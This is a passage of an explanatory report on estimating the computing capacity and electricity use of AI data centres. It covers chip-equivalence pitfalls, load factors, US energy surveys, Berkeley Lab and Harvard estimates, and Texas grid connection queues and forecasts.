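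The article estimates that Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. Epoch AI has since increased its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which raises the ratio to 18.

At Horinger, power growth may even overstate computing growth. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 IT power will grow 2.1-fold, to 351 MW, but computing capacity only 1.7-fold, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The next building is due to use Huawei's Ascend 950, which has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100 and less than the older 910C. According to Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chips, the 950 has much less silicon for calculations. Many of the 910C's main components reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose less mature process probably makes large chips too expensive. Newer chips from Nvidia and Google do more computing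 per watt, but this pattern can fail for a company that has lost access to its best supplier.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory, software and the connections between chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit but warns against relying on FLOP/s alone. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. Huawei connects more chips in one high-speed system, 384 to Nvidia's 72, which makes up some of the difference on large jobs.

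### Common mistakes

Several mistakes are easy to make because the same data sheet gives different values for quantities with similar names. The table shows how each mistake changes the 100 MW estimate.

| Mistake | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---:|
| Using the B200's sparse rating with the H100's dense one | 2.0 |
| Counting each B200 as a two-chip "superchip" | 2.0 |
| Using the superchip's power for a single chip | 0.44 |
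| Assuming B200s when the chips are H100s | 1.8 |
| Assuming full racks when 76% are in use | 1.3 |

A *sparse* rating assumes that half the numbers in certain calculations are zero, so the chip can skip them. It is double the *dense* rating, which counts only calculations the chip performs. Epoch AI halves sparse ratings because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs don't use sparsity. Nvidia lists a sparse rating of 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits for the 72 chips in a GB300 rack, but a dense rating for training on its Rubin page. Comparing the two without halving the GB300 rating would make Rubin look 1.75 times as fast per chip, when the true ratio is 3.5.

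A GB200 superchip is a module with two B200s and an ordinary processor. It draws up to 2,700 watts, according to Sun. The GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 of these modules, or 72 B200s. A report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 AI chips, and in Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000. Sun describes a similar confusion with Rubin, where some sources count each of the two pieces of silicon inside a chip as a separate GPU.

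Two mistakes can also offset each other. An analyst who used the superchip's power for one chip and the sparse rating for its speed would get 89% of the correct figure, and comparing it with another estimate would probably not reveal either error.

The phrase "8-bit performance" is ambiguous too, because chips handle whole numbers and numbers with a fractional part (floating-point numbers) at different speeds. The GB300 rack's rating for 8-bit whole numbers is 24 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a thirtieth of its rating for 8-bit floating-point numbers. By the whole-number rating, each of its chips would count as less than a tenth of an H100. The choice of floating-point format also changes the apparent rate of progress. From the GB300's chips to Rubin, the dense rating rises 3.5 times at 8 bits, 2.3 times at 4 bits and 1.6 times at 16 bits. A growth rate in H100-equivalents therefore depends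 partly on which formats chip designers have chosen to speed up.

Empty racks are harder to correct for, because they can't be seen from the building or the data sheet. Horinger's 76% covers the whole district, and many sites have no figure. Chip shortages make the problem worse. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out that China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's power per chip, 1 GW would take about 665,000 chips, and Huawei shipped only around 812,000 in all of 2025.

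## Measuring how much electricity is used

The share of a data centre's power capacity that is in use depends on how many racks are full and how hard the chips in them are working. The owner and the electricity supplier can meter how much electricity the site uses, but they seldom publish the figure. Outsiders therefore estimate it from the site's capacity, shipments of computers or a utility's sales.

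### Load factors

With capacity in gigawatts, the formula is:

Electricity used in a year (TWh) = power capacity × load factor × 8.76

Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 20.4 GW of facility power at the end of November 2026. At its load factor of 60–80%, these sites would use 107 to 143 TWh a year. The 36 TWh difference between those estimates is more than the 30.8 TWh that all of Google's data centres used in 2024, according to devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills*.

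Empty racks and chips that draw less than their rated power explain much of the gap between capacity and use. An H100 server rated at 1.28 kW per chip draws about 1 kW per chip on real jobs, or 78% of its rating. If only 76% of the racks are occupied, as in the district around Huawei's Horinger site, the load factor falls to about 59%. Epoch AI's range therefore roughly covers halls from three-quarters full to completely full, with the chips busy in both cases. A new building that is still filling up could have a load factor well below 60%.

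The formula should use the average capacity over the year, not December's capacity. If capacity doubles smoothly over twelve months, the average is 72% of the final figure, so using December's figure would overestimate the year's electricity use by 39%. This error is easy to make with AI sites because they grow so quickly.

Load factors based on peak demand don't work in this formula. A 1 GW site that draws 600 MW on average and 800 MW at its peak has a load factor of 60% relative to its capacity, but a utility might give it as 75%, relative to its peak. Multiplying that 75% by 1 GW would give an answer a quarter too high.

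### The public records

Most American records come from the US Energy Information Administration. EIA (2025) lists ten surveys of the electricity industry, some annual, some monthly and one daily. The most useful for this purpose is Form EIA-861, on which utilities report how much electricity they sold in each state to each class of customer. The classes are residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so a data centre's use is usually included in the commercial total and can't be separated from that of offices, shops and hospitals.

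Data centres hardly stand out in national figures for electricity use. Columbia University's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* reports that commercial demand grew by 3% in 2024, compared with 2.5% for industry and 2% for homes. Data centres account for part of the extra commercial growth, but an analyst could not work out their electricity use from it without knowing how much all other businesses used.

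Grid operators publish hourly demand, but only for whole regions. Data centres run through the night, so a new one raises the overnight minimum almost as much as the daytime peak. A 600 MW increase would be obvious in a region that normally uses 5 GW at night. In a region that uses 80 GW, it would be less than 1%, and a warm night could easily hide it.

Sustainability reports give a company's electricity use directly, and many companies have the figure audited. Google reported using 30.8 TWh in a year, an average of 3.5 GW. But that figure covers search, video and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, in every country where Google has data centres. The reports also come out only once a year.

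Since 2024, the European Union has gone further by requiring data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use. But it publishes only totals, not figures for each site. Like the American sales data, these totals cover every kind of data centre, so neither shows how much electricity AI uses.

### Estimates from equipment shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gets around the lack of meter data by counting computers. In the 2025 update of its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start with data on equipment purchases, including planned shipments. They model how much electricity each type of device uses in a year and simulate the cooling for different types of facility in different places. In simplified form:

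Total electricity = installed devices × average power per device × hours × PUE

A million H100s would use 8.76 TWh a year if each drew 1 kW continuously, including its share of the server's power. At a PUE of 1.2, the data centres housing them would use 10.5 TWh in total.

The reference case gives 649 TWh for all American data centres in 2030, an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues then change some of the assumptions to see how far the answer moves:

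| Change to the reference case | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI servers are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh | +20% |
| More GPUs arrive and go into use | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips have shorter working lives | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Less equipment of all kinds goes into use | 578 TWh | −11% |
| Combined high case | 843 TWh | +30% |
| Combined low case | 521 TWh | −20% |

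The biggest single change comes from how heavily the AI servers are used, not from how many there are. This is another form of the load factor problem, because someone who counts chips doesn't have to guess what fraction of a building's capacity is in use, but still has to guess each chip's average power draw.

When shipments are growing fast, a chip's working life has little effect on the number in use, because most chips are new. If shipments double every year, 95% of the chips shipped over the last six years come from the last four, so retiring chips after four years instead of six would reduce the number in use by only 5%. The effect is larger when shipments grow more slowly.

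A model based on shipments includes small and hidden sites that no list of buildings would contain. It also includes sites that generate their own power, since a chip uses the same amount of electricity whoever supplies it. But the model depends on knowing which country the equipment went to and how long it waited to be plugged in, and it does not directly measure any particular site.

The lab also expresses its results as shares of national electricity use, with 11.8% in the reference case and a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The figures in terawatt-hours are safer to compare, because the percentages depend on the national total used. If 649 TWh is 11.8%, the national total in 2030 must be about 5,500 TWh. The Columbia review gives 4,051 TWh for 2025 and cites an EIA forecast of just over 4,230 TWh of retail sales in 2027. Reaching 5,500 TWh by 2030 from there would take growth of about 9% a year,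 far above recent rates, though the lab's total may include electricity that does not count as retail sales. If the total were 4,700 TWh instead, the same 649 TWh would be 13.8%.

News coverage of the update shows how shares can mislead. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts data centres at roughly 4.5% of American electricity now. That share of the 2025 total is about 182 TWh, and an increase from 182 to 649 TWh is a factor of 3.6, rather than the doubling in the headline.

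Estimates of recent use vary much less than the projections. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) quotes the lab's figure for 2023 as 176 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency. For 2024, EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimates 177 to 192 TWh, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates about 200 TWh. For 2030, EPRI projects 380 to 790 TWh. The low end of that range is far below the lab's because EPRI and the lab differ on how many planned sites will open. Forecasters have a mixed record of predicting this.

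### Estimates from site capacity

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, led by researchers at Harvard, starts with buildings instead of computers. It covers 403 sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, with an average facility power capacity of 39.9 MW. Together they had about 16.1 GW, which would come to 141 TWh in a year at full load. The study then applies four load factors:

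| Load factor | Electricity use | Average power | Share of IEA-based total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.48 | 68 TWh | 7.8 GW | 56% |
| 0.58 (central) | 82 TWh | 9.4 GW | 68% |
| 0.663 | 93 TWh | 10.6 GW | 78% |
| 0.70 | 99 TWh | 11.3 GW | 82% |

The researchers chose 0.58 as the central value because it fits both a model of how power flows through a facility and a separate check based on PUE. Epoch AI's 60–80% would give 84 to 113 TWh for the same buildings. Part of the difference may be real, since AI chips tend to be busier than ordinary cloud servers, and some may come from how each source measures capacity. The Harvard-led study uses the most power that a facility's electrical infrastructure can deliver, while Epoch AI often estimates capacity from cooling equipment.

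The last column of the table compares the study's results with about 120 TWh, the amount that large cloud companies' data centres used in 2024 if the IEA's national estimate is right. The study concludes that its sample is "broadly consistent in scale" with that figure. This is a weak test, and it cannot show which load factor is correct, because the share of sites missing from the sample is also unknown. A low load factor with most sites missing would fit the IEA's total, and so would a high load factor with few missing.

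Sarah Smith of Berkeley Lab objects to the whole approach. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation on the previous edition of the lab's report, Smith warns that a facility's nameplate capacity does not necessarily relate to its peak load, or to any value that could be used to estimate consumption. The Harvard-led team deals with this by publishing a range instead of one number. That is reasonable for a national total, but the problem remains, because the errors do not average out if the load factor is too high for every site.

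The study is also out of date for AI. Its 22 Texas sites used an estimated 4.6 TWh in the year to April 2025, an average of about 525 MW. In September 2026, Oracle reported 618 MW of IT power at Stargate Abilene, all of which opened after that period. At a peak PUE of 1.4 and a load factor of 70%, this capacity would use 5.3 TWh a year, more than the 22 sites combined.

### Evidence from electricity sales

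Sales figures are useful because they are measured, and they are most informative in states where data centres are a large part of demand. In Oregon, data centres' share of electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, according to analyses for the state by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025.

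If Oregon's total electricity use had stayed flat, the rise in data centres' share from 3% to 23% would mean that their use grew by about 23% a year. The total grew, so the true rate was higher. That growth is still slow compared with the annual growth in computing capacity at the largest AI sites, partly because the figures include ordinary cloud data centres that opened long before the AI boom.

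A finding like Oregon's requires information about which customers are data centres, which the EIA's customer classes alone don't provide. The amount of this information varies by state. In Oregon, the 56 sites in the Harvard-led study account for 18.6% of 2024 electricity sales, which is plausible given that the figure for all data centres was 23% the following year.

The figures for Virginia are harder to reconcile. The study's 142 sites there used the equivalent of 15.5% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the largest of the state's several electricity suppliers, estimates that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two figures would match if Dominion sold about 55% of Virginia's electricity and no other supplier sold any to data centres. If Dominion's share is larger, or if other suppliers also serve data centres, the study's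 total is too low. Some of the gap comes from growth between the two periods, and some from missing sites, since the study includes only large facilities that its researchers could verify.

When all three methods cover the same state and year, their results can be checked against each other. If the sales total is much higher than the estimate from buildings, the estimate probably leaves out some sites or assumes too low a load factor. If the estimate from buildings is higher, the assumed load factor may be too high, or the sites may be generating their own power.

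### World totals

The United Nations University estimates that the world's data centres used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average draw of 51 GW. Germany's Öko-Institut estimates 485 TWh, or 55 GW. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the IEA's latest projection is that use will double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030. That implies a starting point of around 500 TWh.

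The first two estimates differ by 8%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Raising the assumed average PUE from 1.4 to 1.5 would add 7% to a total. Including cryptocurrency mines or server rooms in ordinary office buildings could also change it noticeably. Changing only the assumptions about how AI servers behave shifts Berkeley Lab's 2030 estimate by 20%. Agreement among world totals is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate, particularly if the researchers used the same shipment data or calibrated their models against each other's results.

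World totals are also a poor guide to AI growth because most of the electricity goes to other work. If AI used 20% of the total and its use doubled in a year while everything else stayed the same, the total would grow by only 20%. An error of a few per cent in the estimate for ordinary servers could be mistaken for a large change in AI's use.

### AI's share

According to devtake, the research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used 93 TWh worldwide in 2025. That is 21% of the United Nations University's total and 19% of the Öko-Institut's. If Gartner's figure covers only the servers, it leaves out their share of cooling and other overheads, which totals for whole facilities include. Multiplying by a ratio of 1.3 to include them would give 121 TWh and raise the shares to 27% and 25%.

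Such percentages depend on what counts as AI. In a 100 MW data centre, AI servers might draw 60 MW and ordinary servers 40 MW, ignoring cooling. A researcher who counts equipment would assign 60% of the electricity to AI. One who classifies whole buildings would assign all of it or none. One who counts the work being done would need to know what the servers are running. If the AI servers spent a third of their time on physics simulations and the ordinary servers spent some of theirs preparing training data, AI's share would be 40% plus an unknown part of the ordinary servers' 40%.

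Counting equipment is the most practical of these approaches, because shipments of AI chips are fairly well known. The Berkeley Lab report separates conventional servers from "accelerated" ones, which contain GPUs or similar chips. Epoch AI classifies buildings, which works for huge dedicated campuses but less well for smaller, more mixed sites. Adding Epoch AI's buildings to Gartner's servers would count much of the electricity twice.

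The figures being compared also have to cover the same period. At the rates calculated earlier, the sites on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026 were using 107 to 143 TWh a year, more than Gartner's figure for all AI servers worldwide in 2025. The two figures can both be right, because Gartner's reflects average use over 2025 and many of the largest sites opened or expanded afterwards. Dividing the late 2026 figure by a 2025 world total would overstate AI's share.

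It is also hard to tell how much electricity each company uses in rented space. A landlord may have one utility connection for a building with a dozen tenants, so the utility's records show one customer and one total. An AI company in the building may have no electricity account of its own. When companies publish their own figures, the landlord and the tenant may both count the same electricity, or each may leave it for the other to report.

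### What utility meters miss

The most serious omission from sales data is behind-the-meter generation. Utilities report the electricity they sell, so their figures leave out the output of a gas turbine that feeds a data centre directly. Abilene's initial turbines have a combined capacity of 360 MW. If they ran at an average of 70% of capacity, they would supply 2.2 TWh a year that would not appear in utility sales or the grid's hourly demand.

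This gap will probably grow. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites Cleanview's finding that a third of planned American data centres are behind the meter, most of them relying on gas. Many may never open, but even a partial shift to on-site generation would distort growth rates based on electricity sales. Suppose data centres in a region bought all their electricity from the grid in the first year. If their use then doubled, and they generated a third of the new total themselves, sales to them would rise by only 33%, and an analyst looking at sales would miss two-thirds of the growth.

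The same problem can make demand appear to fall. A site may start on grid power and move to its own plant, or start on its own plant and move to the grid once a connection arrives. The utility's figures would then drop or jump even though the computing had not changed. Sales records therefore need to be read alongside air permits, turbine counts and, where possible, exhaust measurements. Even then, the turbines' capacity is a poor guide to their output, as the nitrogen oxide measurements at Colossus 2 showed.

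If a company reports the readings from all its meters, adding the electricity it buys from the grid to what it generates gives an accurate total, including cooling and losses. This is the main reason to survey data centres directly instead of relying on their suppliers.

### The move to direct measurement

On 25 March 2026, the EIA launched pilot studies of data centre energy use, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each for data on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

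Participation in the pilots was voluntary. EIA (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April that the type of federal approval it was using required this. The Congressional Research Service notes that an earlier voluntary EIA pilot approached 50 facilities and received nine replies. With a response rate of 18%, the results could easily be unrepresentative, since companies with efficient data centres have more reason to answer.

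On 27 November the EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The survey would cover every American data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News gives the main details from the notice:

- The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year.
- The forms would take 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each.
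- The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for the previous year.
- The EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a federal confidentiality law.
- The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

The notice does not state whether answering would be compulsory. Earlier in the year, the EIA had told senators that it planned to move from voluntary pilots to mandatory reporting, according to devtake. If answering were voluntary and a few of the largest AI companies declined, the survey could have a high response rate and still miss much of the electricity used.

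A complete survey would provide the first measured national total to compare with Berkeley Lab's model. It could also settle the average load factor if the form collects both capacity and consumption. The survey would be much less useful for checking an estimate of a particular site, because the EIA would publish only aggregates. A figure for a state with only one or two large data centres could reveal their owners' data, so the EIA might have to withhold it.

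Form EIA-861 is due to change too. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, writes that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make utilities report their sales to data centres separately. The president signed the act on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), also says that the act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861. Data centres would then no longer be counted only as part of the commercial class, and the figures should allow calculations like Oregon's for every state. They would not include electricity that the sites generate for themselves.

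The reported federal register of large electricity users is probably one run by PJM, with federal approval, and does not cover the whole country. PJM runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a proposal requiring utilities to register users of 50 MW or more, and connects the proposal with PJM. Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that PJM had proposed such a register in July, along with powers to cut the users' supply during shortages.

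With a 50 MW threshold, the register would include most of the sites that matter for the largest training runs, but it would leave out many smaller sites that Form EIA-872 would cover. It would also include large users that are not data centres. Outsiders would benefit only if PJM published the names or at least the totals.

None of these measures would necessarily separate AI from other computing. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group ARI proposes that Congress require reporting of the electricity used by computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, with separate figures for training and inference. Owners could measure the first three with meters inside the building, but to separate training from inference they would also need records of which jobs ran on which chips.

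## Judging connection requests and demand forecasts

Developers usually apply for a grid connection well before a building is finished, and some grid operators publish totals of the applications. These totals give earlier warning of new data centres than satellite images or meter readings, but filing an application is much easier than building a data centre. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests for about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The 474 GW total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

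### From request to energised load

In Texas, a developer applies to connect through the local utility. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, then reviews the engineering studies. According to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), ERCOT set up a central process because more large users were asking to connect on fast schedules. The stage definitions and April 2026 figures below come from ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

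| Stage | Meaning | Power | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No studies submitted | ERCOT knows of the project but lacks the information to review it | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review | ERCOT is checking the studies | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Requirements met | The project has met the connection requirements in ERCOT's planning guide | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energise | The site may draw power but is not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
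| Energised | The site is operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

Even the 5.9 GW overstates what these sites draw together, because it adds up the highest power each one has ever drawn. The status update also gives peaks for a single month, which it dates to March 2025, probably a mistake for 2026. The sites' separate peaks that month added up to 3,883 MW, and their highest combined draw at any moment was 3,801 MW. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW, so the sites were using less than half of their approved power.

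Most applicants ask for power two or three years ahead. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when the load under study had just passed 200 GW, most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028. Other counts show the load reaching that level in autumn 2025, about two and a half years before the target. Some newer requests have start dates as late as 2036. Approval to energise comes much closer to operation, so it is a better guide to the next few months.

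A signed agreement falls between the two, but companies use the word "contracted" loosely. According to Data Center Frontier, the utility AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030. That is almost twice the 22 GW that had met ERCOT's requirements across the whole grid in April.

The total in ERCOT's large load queue can also jump for administrative reasons that have little to do with demand. It rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By 2 April 2026 it was over 410 GW, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor. ERCOT had reported in March that it was still processing 137 new submissions for about 140 GW, or roughly 1 GW each. The increase that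 spring therefore mostly reflected the processing of requests rather than growth in AI.

### Converting requested power into expected power

Comparing an old copy of the queue with later connections shows how much of the planned load arrives on time. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025), a law firm's chart of ERCOT data, shows the queue on 2 June 2025. Large users were due to have 18.2 GW of connected load by the end of that year. Four months after that deadline, 5.9 GW was energised, about a third of the planned load. Another 3.2 GW had approval, bringing the total energised or approved to half.

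ERCOT has made a similar comparison for individual projects. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, report that data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. New large users of all kinds opened about 220 days late on average.

They also looked at "officer letter" projects, for which a utility executive vouches without necessarily having a signed agreement. Of the load from such projects due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. ERCOT (2025) multiplies the two percentages when it plans transmission lines:

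Expected power = requested power × officer letter factor × data centre factor

100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 27.6 MW

If a data centre requested 100 MW for January 2028 and was 220 days late, an analyst would expect it to draw about 28 MW in August 2028. If it had a signed contract, ERCOT's transmission plan would count the full 100 MW, although the data centre could still draw less.

The 28 MW estimate may be too low. If the data centre factor already includes sites that had not opened, multiplying it by the officer letter factor counts the same failures twice, and the estimate should be closer to 50 MW. Both factors also come from recently opened sites. A data centre that opened in late 2024 had only a few months to fill its racks before ERCOT measured it, so its eventual draw could be much higher.

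These factors also cannot be applied to the whole queue. Multiplying 445.8 GW by 0.276 gives 123 GW, more than Texas has ever used for all purposes. The projects with officer letters had at least persuaded a utility executive, whereas 72% of the queue had no studies under review.

Even the discounted forecast looks high so far. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, reports in *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026) that ERCOT's adjusted forecast adds 7.6 GW of new large loads by summer 2026. In April, energised large loads totalled 5.9 GW, including sites that were running before ERCOT made the forecast. The two counts may not cover the same users, but they give no sign that ERCOT discounted too heavily.

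### Why requests exceed what companies build

Some companies request grid connections in several places for a single planned data centre. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, which summarises work by the consultancy Grid Strategies, calls this "ghost booking". A developer who wants one 500 MW site and applies in five places adds 2,500 MW to the totals. A utility can ask its own applicants about other requests, but it may have no way to check for a matching application in another state.

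Other applicants have land but still need a tenant, and their projects can be dropped quickly. Georgia Power's expected large loads fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline, according to the energy consultancy E3 (2025). The load due between winter 2028 and winter 2029 fell by 1.4 GW, so some nearer-term projects were withdrawn too.

A genuine project can also inflate the total requested power for years. A developer planning eight buildings may reasonably request power for all eight, even if only two have customers. Engineers add a margin so that the site never exceeds its connection, and the chips draw less power than their ratings. A forecast that assumes the site will use its full request from opening day overstates how much power it will use and how soon.

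Utilities' forecasts can overstate energy use by more than they overstate power demand. Energy Central reports that utilities project 90 GW of new data centre load by 2030, with an implied load factor of 96%, while independent analysts project about 65 GW. At a 96% load factor, 90 GW would use 757 TWh a year. The analysts' 65 GW would use 427 TWh at a load factor of 75%. The utilities' forecast is therefore 1.4 times the analysts' for power and 1.8 times for energy.

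"Demand" also means different things in different forecasts. S&P Global (2025) cites a 451 Research forecast that the power supplied to American data centres would reach 61.8 GW in 2025 and 134.4 GW in 2030. If data centres drew 61.8 GW all year, they would use 541 TWh, nearly three times what they appear to have used, so the figure must be closer to capacity than to average draw. The 2030 figure is compatible with the 74 GW average in Smith and colleagues' reference case if the load factor is about 55%.

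### What regulators have changed

Texas now asks developers for more evidence. AEP Texas requires them to show proof of finance, provide construction money in advance, pay a study fee and have control of the site. Applicants must also disclose overlapping requests. In June 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved Batch Zero, a process in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. ERCOT will then tell each developer how much power its project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032.

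*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gives the preliminary result for 28 July. "Base load" projects, which have finished their studies, would receive everything they requested.

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Power | Average size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, but ERCOT has not decided whether as base load | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible for a share of the available power | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
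| Left out, no electrical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

The projects without a qualifying study are on average twice the size of the base load ones, so base load projects make up 22% of the list by number but 13% by power. Recent projects may be bigger, or developers may request less power once they have to do the engineering.

Batch Zero excluded more than half of the requested power, but 205 GW was eligible. ERCOT (2026) had expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify. Perhaps many more projects were ready than ERCOT realised, or the tests were easy to pass. Developers must attest that they qualify, and ERCOT (2026) asks a sample of them for supporting documents such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the eventual users.

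The commission has also changed the basis of the state's official forecast. Utilities' figures put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, according to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). ERCOT said it expected less growth and offered the commission two replacements. One would have applied the success rate of computing projects due to start by 1 March 2026, and the other would use Batch Zero. The commission chose Batch Zero's base load figure.

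The 65 GW figure is a much better starting point than 368 GW, but it still assumes that base load projects will use all the power they requested. If they draw 49.8% of it, as earlier data centres did, 65 GW becomes about 32 GW. The rejected option would have used the outcomes of recent projects, which outsiders most need to know. A state rule that took effect in March partly addresses this by making a signed connection agreement the test for including a large user after 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

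In the short term, the changes have left outsiders with fewer reports. The commission let ERCOT skip its May 2026 report on generating capacity and that year's transmission plan. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects before they could advance, and ERCOT (2026) warned that the extra work would delay its long-term forecast. A month later, ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, ERCOT, 2026). It aimed to finish the audit by December (*ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, Walton, 2026).

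According to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026), state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data centre permits by 18 November. An analyst who sees few new Texas permits from late summer 2026 should therefore not take the low number as a sign that AI companies had lost interest, because reviews had been paused.

Federal regulators are pressing other grid operators too. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that the major operators' rules for connecting large users appeared inadequate. The five issues listed in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* include study processes, cost transparency and on-site generation, but not a count of duplicate applications.

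The US Energy Department went further in an October filing about PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. It argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it. Forecasters could use the same records to see what share of the projects filed in a given year had opened, and at what size. They cannot get this from a register that lists only current applicants, because failed projects are removed from it.

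Elsewhere, utilities still use different methods, which E3 says makes their forecasts hard to compare or add up. California builds its forecast from individual projects, but the California Energy Commission (2026) acknowledges it does not know how many applications utilities will receive, how many projects will finish or how much power each will use.

### Chip supply and other ceilings

Developers can file any number of applications, but the supply of chips limits how many AI data centres they can run. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) uses this limit to test US forecasts. The consultancy added up data centre projections covering 77% of the US power market and compared them with forecasts of chip production. Its *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025) reports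 that meeting the projected demand would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, even if chip production grew quickly.

If the other 23% of the market grew in proportion, the whole country would need 117% of world supply:

90% ÷ 0.77 ≈ 117%

If the United States bought half of all the chips, they could support only about 43% of the projected demand. The consultancy called the 90% scenario unrealistic, which seems right because China, Europe and the Gulf states are also buying chips.

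The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the study, but the more important question is how sensitive the result is to its assumptions. A rough calculation for Texas shows the problem. An Nvidia B200 accounts for about 2.5 kW of facility power, using its 1,200-watt rating, the 1.74 overhead factor and a peak PUE of 1.2. The data centre share of the 474 GW of Texas requests is about 427 GW:

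427 GW ÷ 2.5 kW ≈ 170 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide in 2026. The connection requests in Texas alone are for enough power to run about 170 million, more than eight times as many. But a Rubin chip with the reported 2.3 kW rating would account for about 4.8 kW, which reduces the number needed to 89 million. Production is also growing, and if the world's stock doubled every year, it would pass 170 million in about three years.

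Chip supply is therefore a strong upper limit on demand for the next year or two, but a weak one for 2033. It limits total demand without showing which projects will fail. A company may also build a hall and then wait for chips, so chip supply limits how much power data centres can use rather than how much can be built. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2025) lists chip manufacturing, efficiency gains and unpredictable demand for AI services as the three reasons why future demand is uncertain.

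Demand forecasts can also be checked against how quickly power plants are being built. For Texas to reach a peak of 278 GW in 2029, demand would have to rise by more than 180 GW in about three years. Latitude Media reports that the state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. Data centres with their own turbines could avoid some of the shortage, but turbines also take time to make and install.

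National forecasts based on the economy are far lower than the connection queues. The Energy Information Administration expects American electricity use to grow by 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). On a total of about 4,050 TWh, that adds an average of roughly 9 GW of demand a year for all the country's homes, factories and data centres combined.

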